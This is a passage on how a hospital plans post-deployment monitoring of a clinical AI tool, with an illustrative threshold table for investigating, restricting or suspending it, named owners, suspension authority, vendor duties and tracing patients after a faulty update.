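A hospital should decide how it will respond to monitoring results before it sees them, because a popular tool is hard to switch off. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI for liver disease, recommends that a monitoring plan name the responsible staff and the thresholds for action in advance. The plan should also list the possible actions, from an investigation to a return to an earlier version or permanent withdrawal.

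The following plan is for an invented clinic that audits 200 outputs and seeds 40 errors each month. Its normal error rate is 5%, and its normal catch rate is 75%. **The thresholds are illustrative**, and a tool that recommends blood thinners would need stricter ones.

| Signal | Investigate | Restrict | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in the audit | 17–19 | 20–29 | 30 or more |
| Seeded errors caught | 21–24 | 17–20 | 16 or fewer |
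| Typical review time | Under half the time a careful check takes | Still too short a month later | Only in combination with another signal |
| Dangerous errors | One caught before it reached a patient | One that reached a patient without causing serious harm | One that may have caused serious harm, or a second of the same kind that reached a patient |
| Model version | Vendor gives notice of a change | Version changes without notice | New version fails local testing |
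| Log | Some entries incomplete | No log for one day | No log for three days |

The clinic might restrict the tool by limiting it to messages about appointments, adding a second reviewer or reducing the number of outputs per reviewer. If the clinic suspends the tool, clinicians stop seeing its advice, but the software can keep running in the background while someone looks for the cause of the problem.

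Each tool needs a named owner who receives the figures and has to respond to them. IHI, a US nonprofit that works to improve health care, reports that some organizations share this job among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. The mix of skills is sensible, but one of the three still needs the final say, or each may wait for the others to act. DiMe, a professional society for digital medicine, recommends a safety board and, for each model, a named steward and a plan to pause, recalibrate or retire the model.

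A senior clinician responsible for safety should have the power to suspend the tool immediately, without calling a meeting. A deputy needs the same power at night and on weekends. The board can decide when to restart the tool. Neither decision should rest with the person whose budget depends on the tool's savings. Any clinician should be free to stop using the tool for their own patient at once.

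The vendor should monitor its model across all its customers, since it may see a fault too rare for one hospital to notice. But it shouldn't be the only judge of its own product. One participant in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said that hospitals can't leave vendors "to mark their own homework." *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing the monitoring duties explicitly in the purchase contract. The contract should also let the hospital switch the tool off without the vendor's help.

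A clinic can realistically suspend the tool only if staff can work without it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* warns that this may be difficult if staff have lost skills through AI use. A clinic can rehearse by switching off the tool's drafted replies for a day and checking whether staff still answer urgent messages in time.

After a suspension, the hospital must also find patients who already received the faulty advice. Suppose it discovers that a model update stopped the software from listing unread scanned letters. With a complete log, staff can search for every blood thinner the model has recommended since then, open the letters and call the patients who are at risk.
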